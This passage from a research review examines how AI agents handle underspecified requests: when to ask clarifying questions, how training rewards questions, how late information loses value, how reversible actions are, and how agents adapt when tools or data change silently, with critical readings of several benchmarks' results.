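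A 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), found that training on human preferences was correlated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

A second explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct results, can favor guessing. Suppose that every task is fully specified and nobody answers questions. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing, so guessing is better however small p is. In terms of the hotel example, a wrong guess carries no penalty and a question forfeits the whole reward. Trinh and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks, though they don't test it: a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct result that the agent confirmed by asking.

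*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the closest test, using math problems with missing or ambiguous information, where the right response was to decline to answer. Standard reinforcement learning reduced how often models declined by more than 80% in some cases. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

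This is good evidence that the choice of training problems can teach a model to answer when it shouldn't. However, declining to solve a maths problem is simpler than interrupting a long task with a useful question. Repeating the comparison with an agent would require training two copies of the same model, one only on complete requests and the other on a mix of complete and incomplete ones.

### How to reward a good question

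Training can also make models ask better questions, although this doesn't prove that earlier training caused the problem. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Without that final reward, asking a question would raise the expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of matching a gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. Both the questions and the success rate improved on 30 new tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also improved the questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

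Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a smaller model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward has four equal parts:

reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

"New" is the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer. "Varied" is the share that don't resemble the model's other questions. This comparison includes its questions about other bug reports, which stops the model from reusing a template. "Answerable" is the share whose answers appear in the complete report. "Relevant" is the average importance of the information requested, where error messages have a weight of 0.34 and outside references 0.065. The researchers estimated these weights from 700 runs with different details removed, and the ranking of the weights is uncertain. A set of questions that fails one part gets no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant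 questions by making them easy to answer.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Complete report given | 41.6 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of these 250 tasks, so its main advantage was asking 41% fewer questions. Even so, users would have an answer to only 37% of its questions on average.

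Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate dropped to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of the tasks with the same share, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

CLEAT comes closer to calculating the value of information. From the same point in a task, with the same hidden goal, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without it:

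value of asking = (average result after asking) − (average result without asking)

If the agent books the right hotel in three of four runs when it asks about the city and in one of four when it doesn't, the question has a value of 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. A small separate model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks the best available question if its predicted value is above zero. The same runs also train the agent, which is rewarded for runs that go better than the average run without the question. Huang and colleagues keep measuring the value of questions during training because an agent that improves may need an answer less or use it better.

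Training with CLEAT raised a Qwen3-4B agent's accuracy in choosing between asking and proceeding from 65.7% to 84.0% on IN3, a benchmark that mixes complete and incomplete instructions. The best alternative method reached 77.5%. Better judgment didn't always lead to much more success. On customer service tasks for a telecom company, the agent trained with CLEAT solved 24.9%, and the best alternative solved 24.2%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On another benchmark, the CLEAT agent obtained every missing detail for only 35% of the requests.

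Neither CLARITI nor CLEAT has shown gains with real users or on very long tasks. CLARITI asks all its questions before work begins, and the coding agent then has at most 30 rounds. CLEAT's tests include travel choices and customer service with a limited number of turns, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested evolving goals. Their method also needs to restart a task from the same point many times, which is easy in a simulation but impossible once an agent has paid a real deposit.

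### The case for guessing

The organiser can quickly fix a clumsy title on the meeting's calendar entry. Even if the agent were sure to choose a clumsy one, the mistake would cost less than a €50 interruption, so the agent should choose a title without asking. None of the three training methods measures what an interruption costs a real person. HiL-Bench's penalty of 0.1 is arbitrary, CLARITI's reward doesn't depend on the number of questions, and CLEAT penalises questions only if the benchmark sets a penalty.

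An agent can also fill some gaps by looking for the answer itself. In Ambig-SWE, several models asked the user which files to change, although they could have found this in the code. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They learned roughly as much from about four questions as DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen3 Coder did from five or six.

If a request has only a few possible meanings, the agent can sometimes respond to each of them. Zhang, Knox and Choi mention this option for factual queries. It would also work for drafting an itinerary, but not for paying a deposit.

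Another, less obvious drawback of asking questions is that people may spend less time reading the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with an assistant's help. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent 55 seconds reading the answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

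They also accepted more answers without changes. The share rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers, which saved them needless work, but also from 39% to 52% for answers that broke one of their stated requirements. Some of the increase may be because the assistant had asked about their preferences, so its answers fit those preferences better.

People were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part it hadn't asked about. An example of the second kind is an assistant that asks whether users want to install a smart lock themselves, then recommends one that suits this preference but arrives a week after the deadline.

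## When does an answer come too late to help?

The organiser's message "I meant Lisbon" is worth as much as a complete request if it arrives before the agent starts, but it loses some of that value once the agent has paid for a hotel in Frankfurt. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint from a team at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured how quickly the value falls.

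### Giving the answer at a fixed moment

Gulati and colleagues prevented the agent from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves, because an agent that asks late may also ask badly, which would confuse the effect of timing with that of skill. They used 84 incomplete requests from LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only.

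For each task and model, they first ran the agent three times on the complete request and took the average number of actions, B. In the test runs, a message with the missing information arrived at a fraction t of that number:

action before the message = max(1, ⌊B × t⌋)

The fractions were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. If B is 20, the 30% message arrives after the sixth action. MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% message arrives after the first or second action.

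One MCP-Atlas task asks for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table, but without clarification the models wrote JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. Models that learned of the preference at the 10% mark wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

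Gulati and colleagues also ran every task with the complete request, and again with the missing information never supplied. They made over 6,000 runs, three per condition, and counted a task as solved if at least one of the three succeeded.

### How much work is already committed

Gulati and colleagues explain the effect of timing with a simple model. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing item. VOI(t) is the value of getting the item at time t, which here is the rise in the success rate over never getting it. The model puts a ceiling on that value:

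VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

If half of the actions so far depend on the missing item, the answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. These are the results for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where agents that never got the information solved 40% of the tasks:

| Agent learns the goal | Tasks solved (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the maximum gain | Highest C(t) the ceiling allows |
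|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| At 10% | 78 | 38 | 95% | 0.05 |
| At 30% | 50 | 10 | 25% | 0.75 |
| At 50% | 44 | 4 | 10% | 0.90 |
| At 70% | 39 | −1 | none | 1 |

At 30%, the gain is a quarter of the maximum, so at most three quarters of the actions could have depended on the goal. The last column shows only what is possible under the model, because nobody measured C(t) itself.

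The ceiling is based on the assumption that committed actions can't be undone, which is often false. Across MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions before the 10% message did not appear in the runs with a complete request. Some may have been useful exploration, but if even a few depended on the missing goal, C was well above 0.05. The agents still recovered almost the full gain, presumably because they could redo those actions.

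In the staff meeting example, suppose the agent reads the calendar, compares flights to Frankfurt, compares hotels there, picks one and drafts a budget. Four of the five actions depend on the city, so C is 0.8 and under the model the organiser's answer keeps at most a fifth of its value. In practice, the agent could repeat those four actions for Lisbon in a few minutes. If its sixth action is to pay the nonrefundable €2,000 deposit, C rises only to about 0.83, but the answer then comes too late to save the money.

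### Goals, inputs and constraints

Gulati and colleagues expected missing goals to cause harm early, because every later action builds on them. They expected missing inputs, such as a file's location, to matter more gradually, because the agent can look for them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the number after each type is how many task-model pairs it covers.

| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
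|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint (23) | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

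Their main conclusion is that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while input information stays useful until about 50%. The figures support this only loosely. On MCP-Atlas, learning the input at 50% raised success by 3 points, or about one of 28 pairs, and learning the goal then raised it by 4. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at 30% still raised success by 35 points. The steep early fall therefore comes from one benchmark, where the drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five of 18 pairs.

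On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of learning a constraint fell from 25 points when agents learned it 10% of the way through the task to 12 points at 90%. The MCP-Atlas results can't show whether the timing of a constraint matters, because agents did no better with the complete request than without the constraint.

In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues also write that clarification of any type does more harm than good after the midpoint of a run. Their results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through the run solved 68% of the tasks, compared with 56% if they never learned it, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. The success rate fell clearly below the "never told" rate only for inputs on MCP-Atlas, where it was 8 points lower at 90%, a difference of about two pairs.

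There is little evidence that late information generally does harm, though it can in particular cases. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, they rescaled the finished numbers and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

The estimated benefits of late messages on SWE-Bench Pro may be too high, however. On some of its tasks, agents given the complete request took an average of one action, so all five messages arrived after the first action and even the "90%" message wasn't late. In several cells, agents also did better with the message than with the complete request, either by chance or because a separate message stands out more than the same words in a long description.

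TheAgentCompany adds little evidence about timing because its tasks were too hard. Even with complete requests, agents solved only 20% of the tasks in the goal group and 29% in the input group. Timing made no consistent difference. These results also weaken the argument that timing effects come from the tasks rather than the models. Results for individual tasks were most similar across models on this benchmark, but that could simply be because some tasks are easier than others.

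Late messages did not hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance on Zou and colleagues' web tasks, where finished work remained useful. All the models in both studies date from 2025, and no one has yet repeated the timing experiment with newer ones.

### When models ask of their own accord

Gulati and colleagues then gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each in 100 sessions, using seven tasks from TheAgentCompany.

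| Model | Sessions with a question | Average position of the first question | Sessions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

The instructions warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini still asked no questions, but these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

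Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. This is plausible for questions about goals, but the conclusion combines results from two sets of tasks. The models asked their questions on TheAgentCompany, while the evidence for the narrow early window comes mostly from MCP-Atlas. A later question also doesn't necessarily mean a worse result, since Claude asked later and less often than GPT-5.2 and solved more tasks. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every request had something missing and the model asked in only about half its sessions.

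### Where failed runs become hopeless

A later study measured directly how long a task can still be saved. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took failed attempts at software repairs and restored the agent's working environment as it was at various steps. From each of these steps they let the agent continue many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates

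V(t) = P(success | everything up to step t, with the remaining steps)

If the agent succeeds in six of eight continuations from step 10 and in one of eight from step 11, the action at step 11 caused most of the damage. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step from which V stays below 15%, allowing for sampling error. They found one in all 47 failed runs of the first agent they tested, using about 331 continuations per run. The largest drop in V came at a median of 27% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later. A correction between the two might therefore have helped.

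These moments are hard to recognise by reading the record. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the failed runs and marked the step they judged to be the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success had not fallen, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

The requests in these tasks left nothing out, so the agents failed through their own mistakes. After the point of no return, the agent can no longer recover on its own, but a message from the user might still help if there are enough steps left to act on it.

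### Which actions can be taken back

For the company meeting, the limit depends on the hotel's refund policy as well as on the agent. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them:

| Class | Meaning | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | changes nothing outside the agent | searching for flights |
| Reversible | the agent can undo it exactly | drafting a budget |
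| Compensable | the agent can repair it at a cost | cancelling a booking for a fee |
| Irreversible | no acceptable repair exists | paying a nonrefundable deposit |

They argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". A better model can't unsend an email, but a tool that saves emails as drafts would allow them to be changed before they are sent.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on simulated event planning, travel booking and publishing tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Right after the first action that the agent couldn't simply undo, the user asked for something that contradicted it, such as an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent, DeepSeek-V3, then went back to the earliest conflicting action, repaired what it could and replanned the rest. Another copy of DeepSeek graded the results from 1 to 5.

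When every available action either had no lasting effects or could be undone exactly, these runs scored 3.70, only 0.19 points below the 3.89 scored when the agent knew about the change from the start. With less reversible sets of tools, the gap ranged from 0.44 to 0.77, although it didn't grow steadily as the share of hard-to-undo tools rose. This fits the idea that late changes do less harm when actions can be reversed, but the model is old and the tools were imitations. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing of the change, but they used a scripted stand-in for the language model, so their test shows how their procedure counts lost work, not how a real agent copes.

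Some harnesses prepare for mistakes. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and STRATUS, which saves a checkpoint before each group of actions and can return to it. Among the long-running agents surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability, and undoing something outside the agent's own records, such as a payment, is even rarer. The benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench, in which agents change accounts and bookings, check whether an action was right but not whether the agent could reverse a wrong one.

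An agent can also protect itself by searching and drafting first. This work can reveal gaps that the request alone didn't, which helps the agent ask a better question about "somewhere central", and a wrong guess is easy to correct until the deposit is due. The agent should ask just before it pays, because a mistake is harder to correct after that, but none of these studies tested this timing with real payments.

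### Approving a plan before work begins

Many coding tools offer a plan mode, in which the agent shows the user a plan and waits for approval before changing anything. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents the reasoning as a hypothesis that early effort by the user should save effort later and make success more likely, partly because a plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 people. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a household budget and a weekly schedule, one with the plan mode and one without it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In plan mode, it could read the workbook but not edit it. It asked questions, proposed up to seven steps and started only when the user pressed a button.

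| | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated after the agent had edited the workbook | 14% | 41% |
| Messages spent refining the result | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| All messages | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes per task | 10.4 | 8.8 |

The plan mode led people to give information earlier, when it can prevent wrong work. Most of this came from the questions, which prompted 44% of all requirements, while the plan itself prompted about 8%. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw. The finished workbooks were similar with and without the plan mode, perhaps because spreadsheet edits are easy to correct, so a late requirement does little damage. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature.

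Planning without the user doesn't bring the same benefit. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), agents given partly specified requests wrote a plan and then carried it out without review. The share of tasks they solved completely stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then followed a plan that covered only part of the task.

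Approval helps only if the user can see the wrong guess. In a lab study of another planning tool, *Cocoa* (2024), people accepted most of the agent's proposed steps without changes. If the agent wrongly guesses Frankfurt, an organiser who reads "pay the deposit for a hotel in Frankfurt" will probably object. But if the step says only "book a central hotel within the budget", the organiser has no reason to object and will find out about Frankfurt only after the agent has paid.

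## When should an agent drop its plan?

An agent planning the staff meeting would rarely miss a change if it reread the organiser's messages, the participant list and the hotel prices before every action, but it would get little done. If it never checked them again, it would work quickly but might plan the meeting for the wrong city. Researchers in automated planning studied this trade-off long before language models existed.

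### Bold and cautious robots

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a grid while holes and obstacles appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how fast this world changes and how the robot decides when to reconsider its plan. They hypothesized that the best way to decide this depends largely on the environment.

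In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this with a simpler version without tiles, in which the robot scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold robot carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step. The world keeps changing while the robot plans. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of the available points that each robot earned.

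The bold robot did better when the world changed slowly, because its plans usually stayed valid while the cautious robot wasted time rechecking its own. When the world changed quickly, the cautious robot could do better, because it gave up sooner on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones nearby. This advantage shrank as planning took more time.

A rough calculation shows how the two factors trade off. Suppose that a check costs as much as c steps of work, that the agent checks every k steps, and that at each step there is a small chance q of a change that makes the current plan useless. On average, the agent discovers such a change about k/2 steps late, so

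loss per step ≈ c / k + q × k / 2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the work wasted on a dead plan. The total is smallest when

k = √(2c / q)

If a check takes one step and a change happens about once in 50 steps, the agent should check every ten steps. If changes happen four times as often, it should check every five. If changes happen once in 50 steps but a check takes four steps, it should check every 20. The formula treats all wasted steps as equally bad, so it doesn't apply to a step that pays a nonrefundable deposit of €2,000. The agent should check before that step, however recently it last checked.

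### Repairing the plan or starting again

Once the agent knows that the meeting is moving from Lisbon to Porto, it can repair the old plan by changing the parts that no longer fit, or it can plan the rest of the job from scratch. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) showed that, in the worst case, repairing a plan is no less work than making a new one.

A planning problem consists of the possible conditions, the available actions, the starting state and the goal. The question is whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Plan repair adds an old plan and a number k, and the question is whether some sequence reaches the new goal while keeping at least k steps of the old plan. When k is zero, the two questions are the same, so repair is at least as hard as planning in the worst case.

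Repairing a plan can be even harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a computer can solve quickly, but for which keeping as much of the old plan as possible is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even if the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition, such as the city. The extra difficulty comes from choosing which steps to keep. A 30-step plan has over a billion subsets of steps, and a subset that looks promising may not fit any complete plan.

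These results concern the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much easier. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared the two approaches in experiments and found that its repair method kept more of the old plan and could also produce the new one faster. The repair method doesn't have to find the largest possible set of reusable steps, the requirement that makes the problem so hard in Nebel and Koehler's analysis.

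Plan stability means that the new plan stays close to the old one. A simple measure is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Suppose the agent has blocked the dates in everyone's calendar and bought the flights, and the prices are as follows:

| | Old plan | Repaired plan | Fresh plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–14 May | 12–14 May | 12–14 May |
| Travel | flights to Lisbon | flights to Lisbon, then a train to Porto | flights to Porto |
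| Hotel | Lisbon | Porto | Porto |
| Dinner | Lisbon | Porto | Porto |
| Extra travel cost | – | €720 for train tickets | €1,200 to change the flights |

The repaired plan drops two actions and adds three, so it differs from the old one by five. The fresh plan drops three and adds three, so it differs by six. The repaired plan is therefore more stable, and it is €480 cheaper. But the train takes about three hours each way, which adds up to 72 hours of travel for the 12 people. Most organisers would probably rather pay to change the flights.

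Stability matters more where other people have already acted on the plan. A new plan might move the dinner from Tuesday to Wednesday for no particular reason, and everyone who had arranged their evening around it would have to rearrange it. Nebel and Koehler likewise recommend keeping as many steps as possible only when keeping them is important in itself, not to save computing time.

Each approach has its own typical mistake. An agent that repairs its plan may keep a conclusion that is no longer true, such as the note about the remaining €6,000. An agent that starts again may plan from the original request instead of the present situation, and buy 12 flights to Porto without cancelling the ones to Lisbon.

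### When the working tool changes without notice

The organiser's message about Porto gives the agent a reason to reconsider its plan. When nobody announces a change, the agent has to find that reason in its own results. The next two studies change the agent's tools or environment while the user's goal stays the same. They show whether an agent abandons an approach that has stopped working, which it also has to do when the goal changes, but they can't show how well it understands a new goal.

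Language models often settle into a routine, even though they choose every action anew with the whole record in front of them, like the cautious robot. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a card-sorting test for people in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The agent handles 90 requests in a row, such as finding a 75-minute slot for two colleagues and drafting an email about it. It has three groups of five calendar tools, and each group does the same job under different names. Only one group works at any time, and calls to the other two return a bare failure message.

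Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copies the session and continues it in three ways: A works again, B keeps working, or C works for the first time. The copies where the group changed split again after turn 65. All copies share the same history up to the first split, so any difference from the copy where B keeps working is due to the change or to chance.

The accuracy score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

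Φ = s₁ × s₂ × …

The table gives this score after turn 65, then the percentage of the last 25 turns in which the agent completed the task. To complete a turn, the agent must call at least one working calendar tool and the necessary supporting tools, and must not send or book anything without being asked.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 / 98% | 0.27 / 100% | 0.14 / 87% |
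| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 / 94% | 0.41 / 75% | 0.38 / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 / 80% | 0.45 / 74% | 0.15 / 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 / 100% | 0.31 / 99% | 0.06 / 60% |

GPT-5.5 completes most turns but scores low because it often calls tools from several groups in the same turn. If it called one tool from each of three groups every turn, only a third of its calls would go to the group that works. After two changes, its score would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11, even if it had completed every request.

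GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 in the control copies, where B keeps working, and 0.27 when the working group changed back to A. Its low score therefore mostly reflects how it usually behaves rather than a reaction to the change. DeepSeek's score halved to 0.41 when the group changed. Without the control, DeepSeek would seem to have adapted better than GPT-5.5, even though it failed a quarter of the turns and GPT-5.5 failed none.

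In one DeepSeek run, the agent chose tool group A at the start and never switched, although group A stopped working after turn 15. At turn 41, the user wanted a slot on Tuesday morning. The agent tried two tools from group A, noted "All failed", took an afternoon time from a tool that compares time zones, and drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 requests. In another run, Xiaomi's MiMo model responded to the failures by making eight calendar calls instead of three, none of them to the group that worked.

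Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and not mix groups in a turn. Averaged over all nine versions of the session, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. Part of GPT-5.5's gain comes from the scoring, because the instruction forbids the mixing that had kept its score down. DeepSeek's gain is a clearer improvement, because it had missed the working group in 36% of turns after a change to C and never missed it with the instruction.

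A clearer failure message didn't have this effect. When the failed tools reported that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 on the path from A to B to C and back to A, compared with 0.06 before, and DeepSeek's score also barely moved. Each model had only four or five runs with the new message, but the results suggest that the models needed a rule for what to do after a failure more than they needed clearer evidence that a tool had failed.

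Ye's tools either always work or always fail, so one failed call shows that a group has stopped working. Real tools also fail at random, and an agent that dropped a tool after every error would switch too often. Calling several groups, as GPT-5.5 does, is a reasonable precaution when looking up free times, but when booking hotels it could lead the agent to pay three deposits.

### Seeing the change but not acting on it

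Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.5 first solved a task, and a language model listed the solution's assumptions, such as the agent being able to write to a certain folder. The researchers' software then made one of these assumptions false, perhaps by setting the folder to read-only. The instructions stayed the same and didn't mention the change.

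Singh and colleagues kept a changed task only if the original solution failed on it, an adapted solution succeeded, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. They selected 345 pairs of tasks from three collections and gave each model five attempts per task. The table shows average success rates, in percent, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
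|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
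| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and models that did well on the original tasks did not always adapt well. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4 mini scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points lower on the changed ones. GPT-5.5's results are probably somewhat inflated, because the selection removed any task it could not solve. The changes affected the other models' work too, since at least 90% of runs encountered the part that had changed.

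Singh and colleagues also ran the Endless Terminals tasks with a sentence in the instructions that described the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents had simply failed to notice the change. The records of their work suggest otherwise. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the runs on the changed tasks and marked how far each agent got:

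| | Recognised the change | Found the cause | Revised its approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Grok noticed that something was different as often as GPT-5.5 did, but in a third of all runs it noticed and then either didn't find the cause or found it and didn't change its approach. Weaker models more often repeated commands that had already failed, and gave up sooner. On the changed tasks, the weaker models used less than one extra turn on average, while GPT-5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek used 1.4 to 2.2. A description at the start probably helps because it names the cause, which an error message often doesn't, and because the agent reads it before committing to an approach.

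More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

Training on tasks in which nothing unexpected happens doesn't seem to teach adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and tested it on new tasks:

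| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 |
| The same, and the model labels each action | 64.3 | 37.9 |

Ordinary training raised success on original and changed tasks in proportion, so the model's success rate on changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of its rate on the originals. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones raised that ratio to about a half. In the last version, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, which may have encouraged it to look for the cause of a failure before trying again. The gains were much smaller on the harder TB-Lite tasks, where the mixed training raised success after a change from 2.7% to 5.0%.

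Each of these tasks contains a single change, which the agent runs into while doing the work. A read-only folder, for example, produces an error as soon as the agent tries to write to it. But the agent gets no such signal when a colleague adds two names to the participant list of a meeting it has already booked.

### Weeks of silent changes

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, comes closer to that situation. Its 200 tasks simulate longer projects, such as a family trip, a rental dispute or a renovation, with a median length of 29 days. Programs stand in for 22 services, including email, calendars, banks and hotel booking. Of the 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 change the data without any message, for instance by delaying a flight.

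In this world, the agent gets a turn only when a message, a report from a service or a notification arrives, so it has to recheck old bookings during turns about something else. Some of the user's requirements are also hidden in background documents. For a 20-day trip to Japan, the mother's passport expires too soon for entry and the father needs a doctor's letter for his insulin, but neither is stated as a requirement.

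A program grades the bookings, files, emails and replies with about 60 checks per task. The overall score is the percentage of checks passed, averaged over three runs, with more weight given to serious errors such as exceeding the budget. The other columns give unweighted percentages. "Follow-up" covers checks on whether the agent carried a change through into its plan or recovered from it.

| Model | Overall score | Follow-up checks passed | Stage checks passed, first third → last third |
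|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 52.0 → 37.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 47.4 → 33.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 | 26.8 | 42.5 → 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 46.8 → 34.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 45.9 → 32.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 42.2 → 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 18.5 | 42.6 → 27.4 |

The researchers conclude that the models routinely miss changes that nobody announced. The low follow-up scores fit this, but the models did about as badly on record-keeping (19% to 28%) and on safety and privacy (23% to 31%). The researchers sorted the checks into these categories by keywords in their names, a method they describe as indicative rather than exact. They didn't run the same tasks with the silent changes announced, so the scores don't distinguish an agent that never noticed a delayed flight from one that noticed and handled it badly.

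The overall scores may also understate how useful the agents were. All the models almost always failed checks that require a particular lasting record. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor record-keeping, but some checks may also require a form of record that a user wouldn't miss. No human results are available for comparison.

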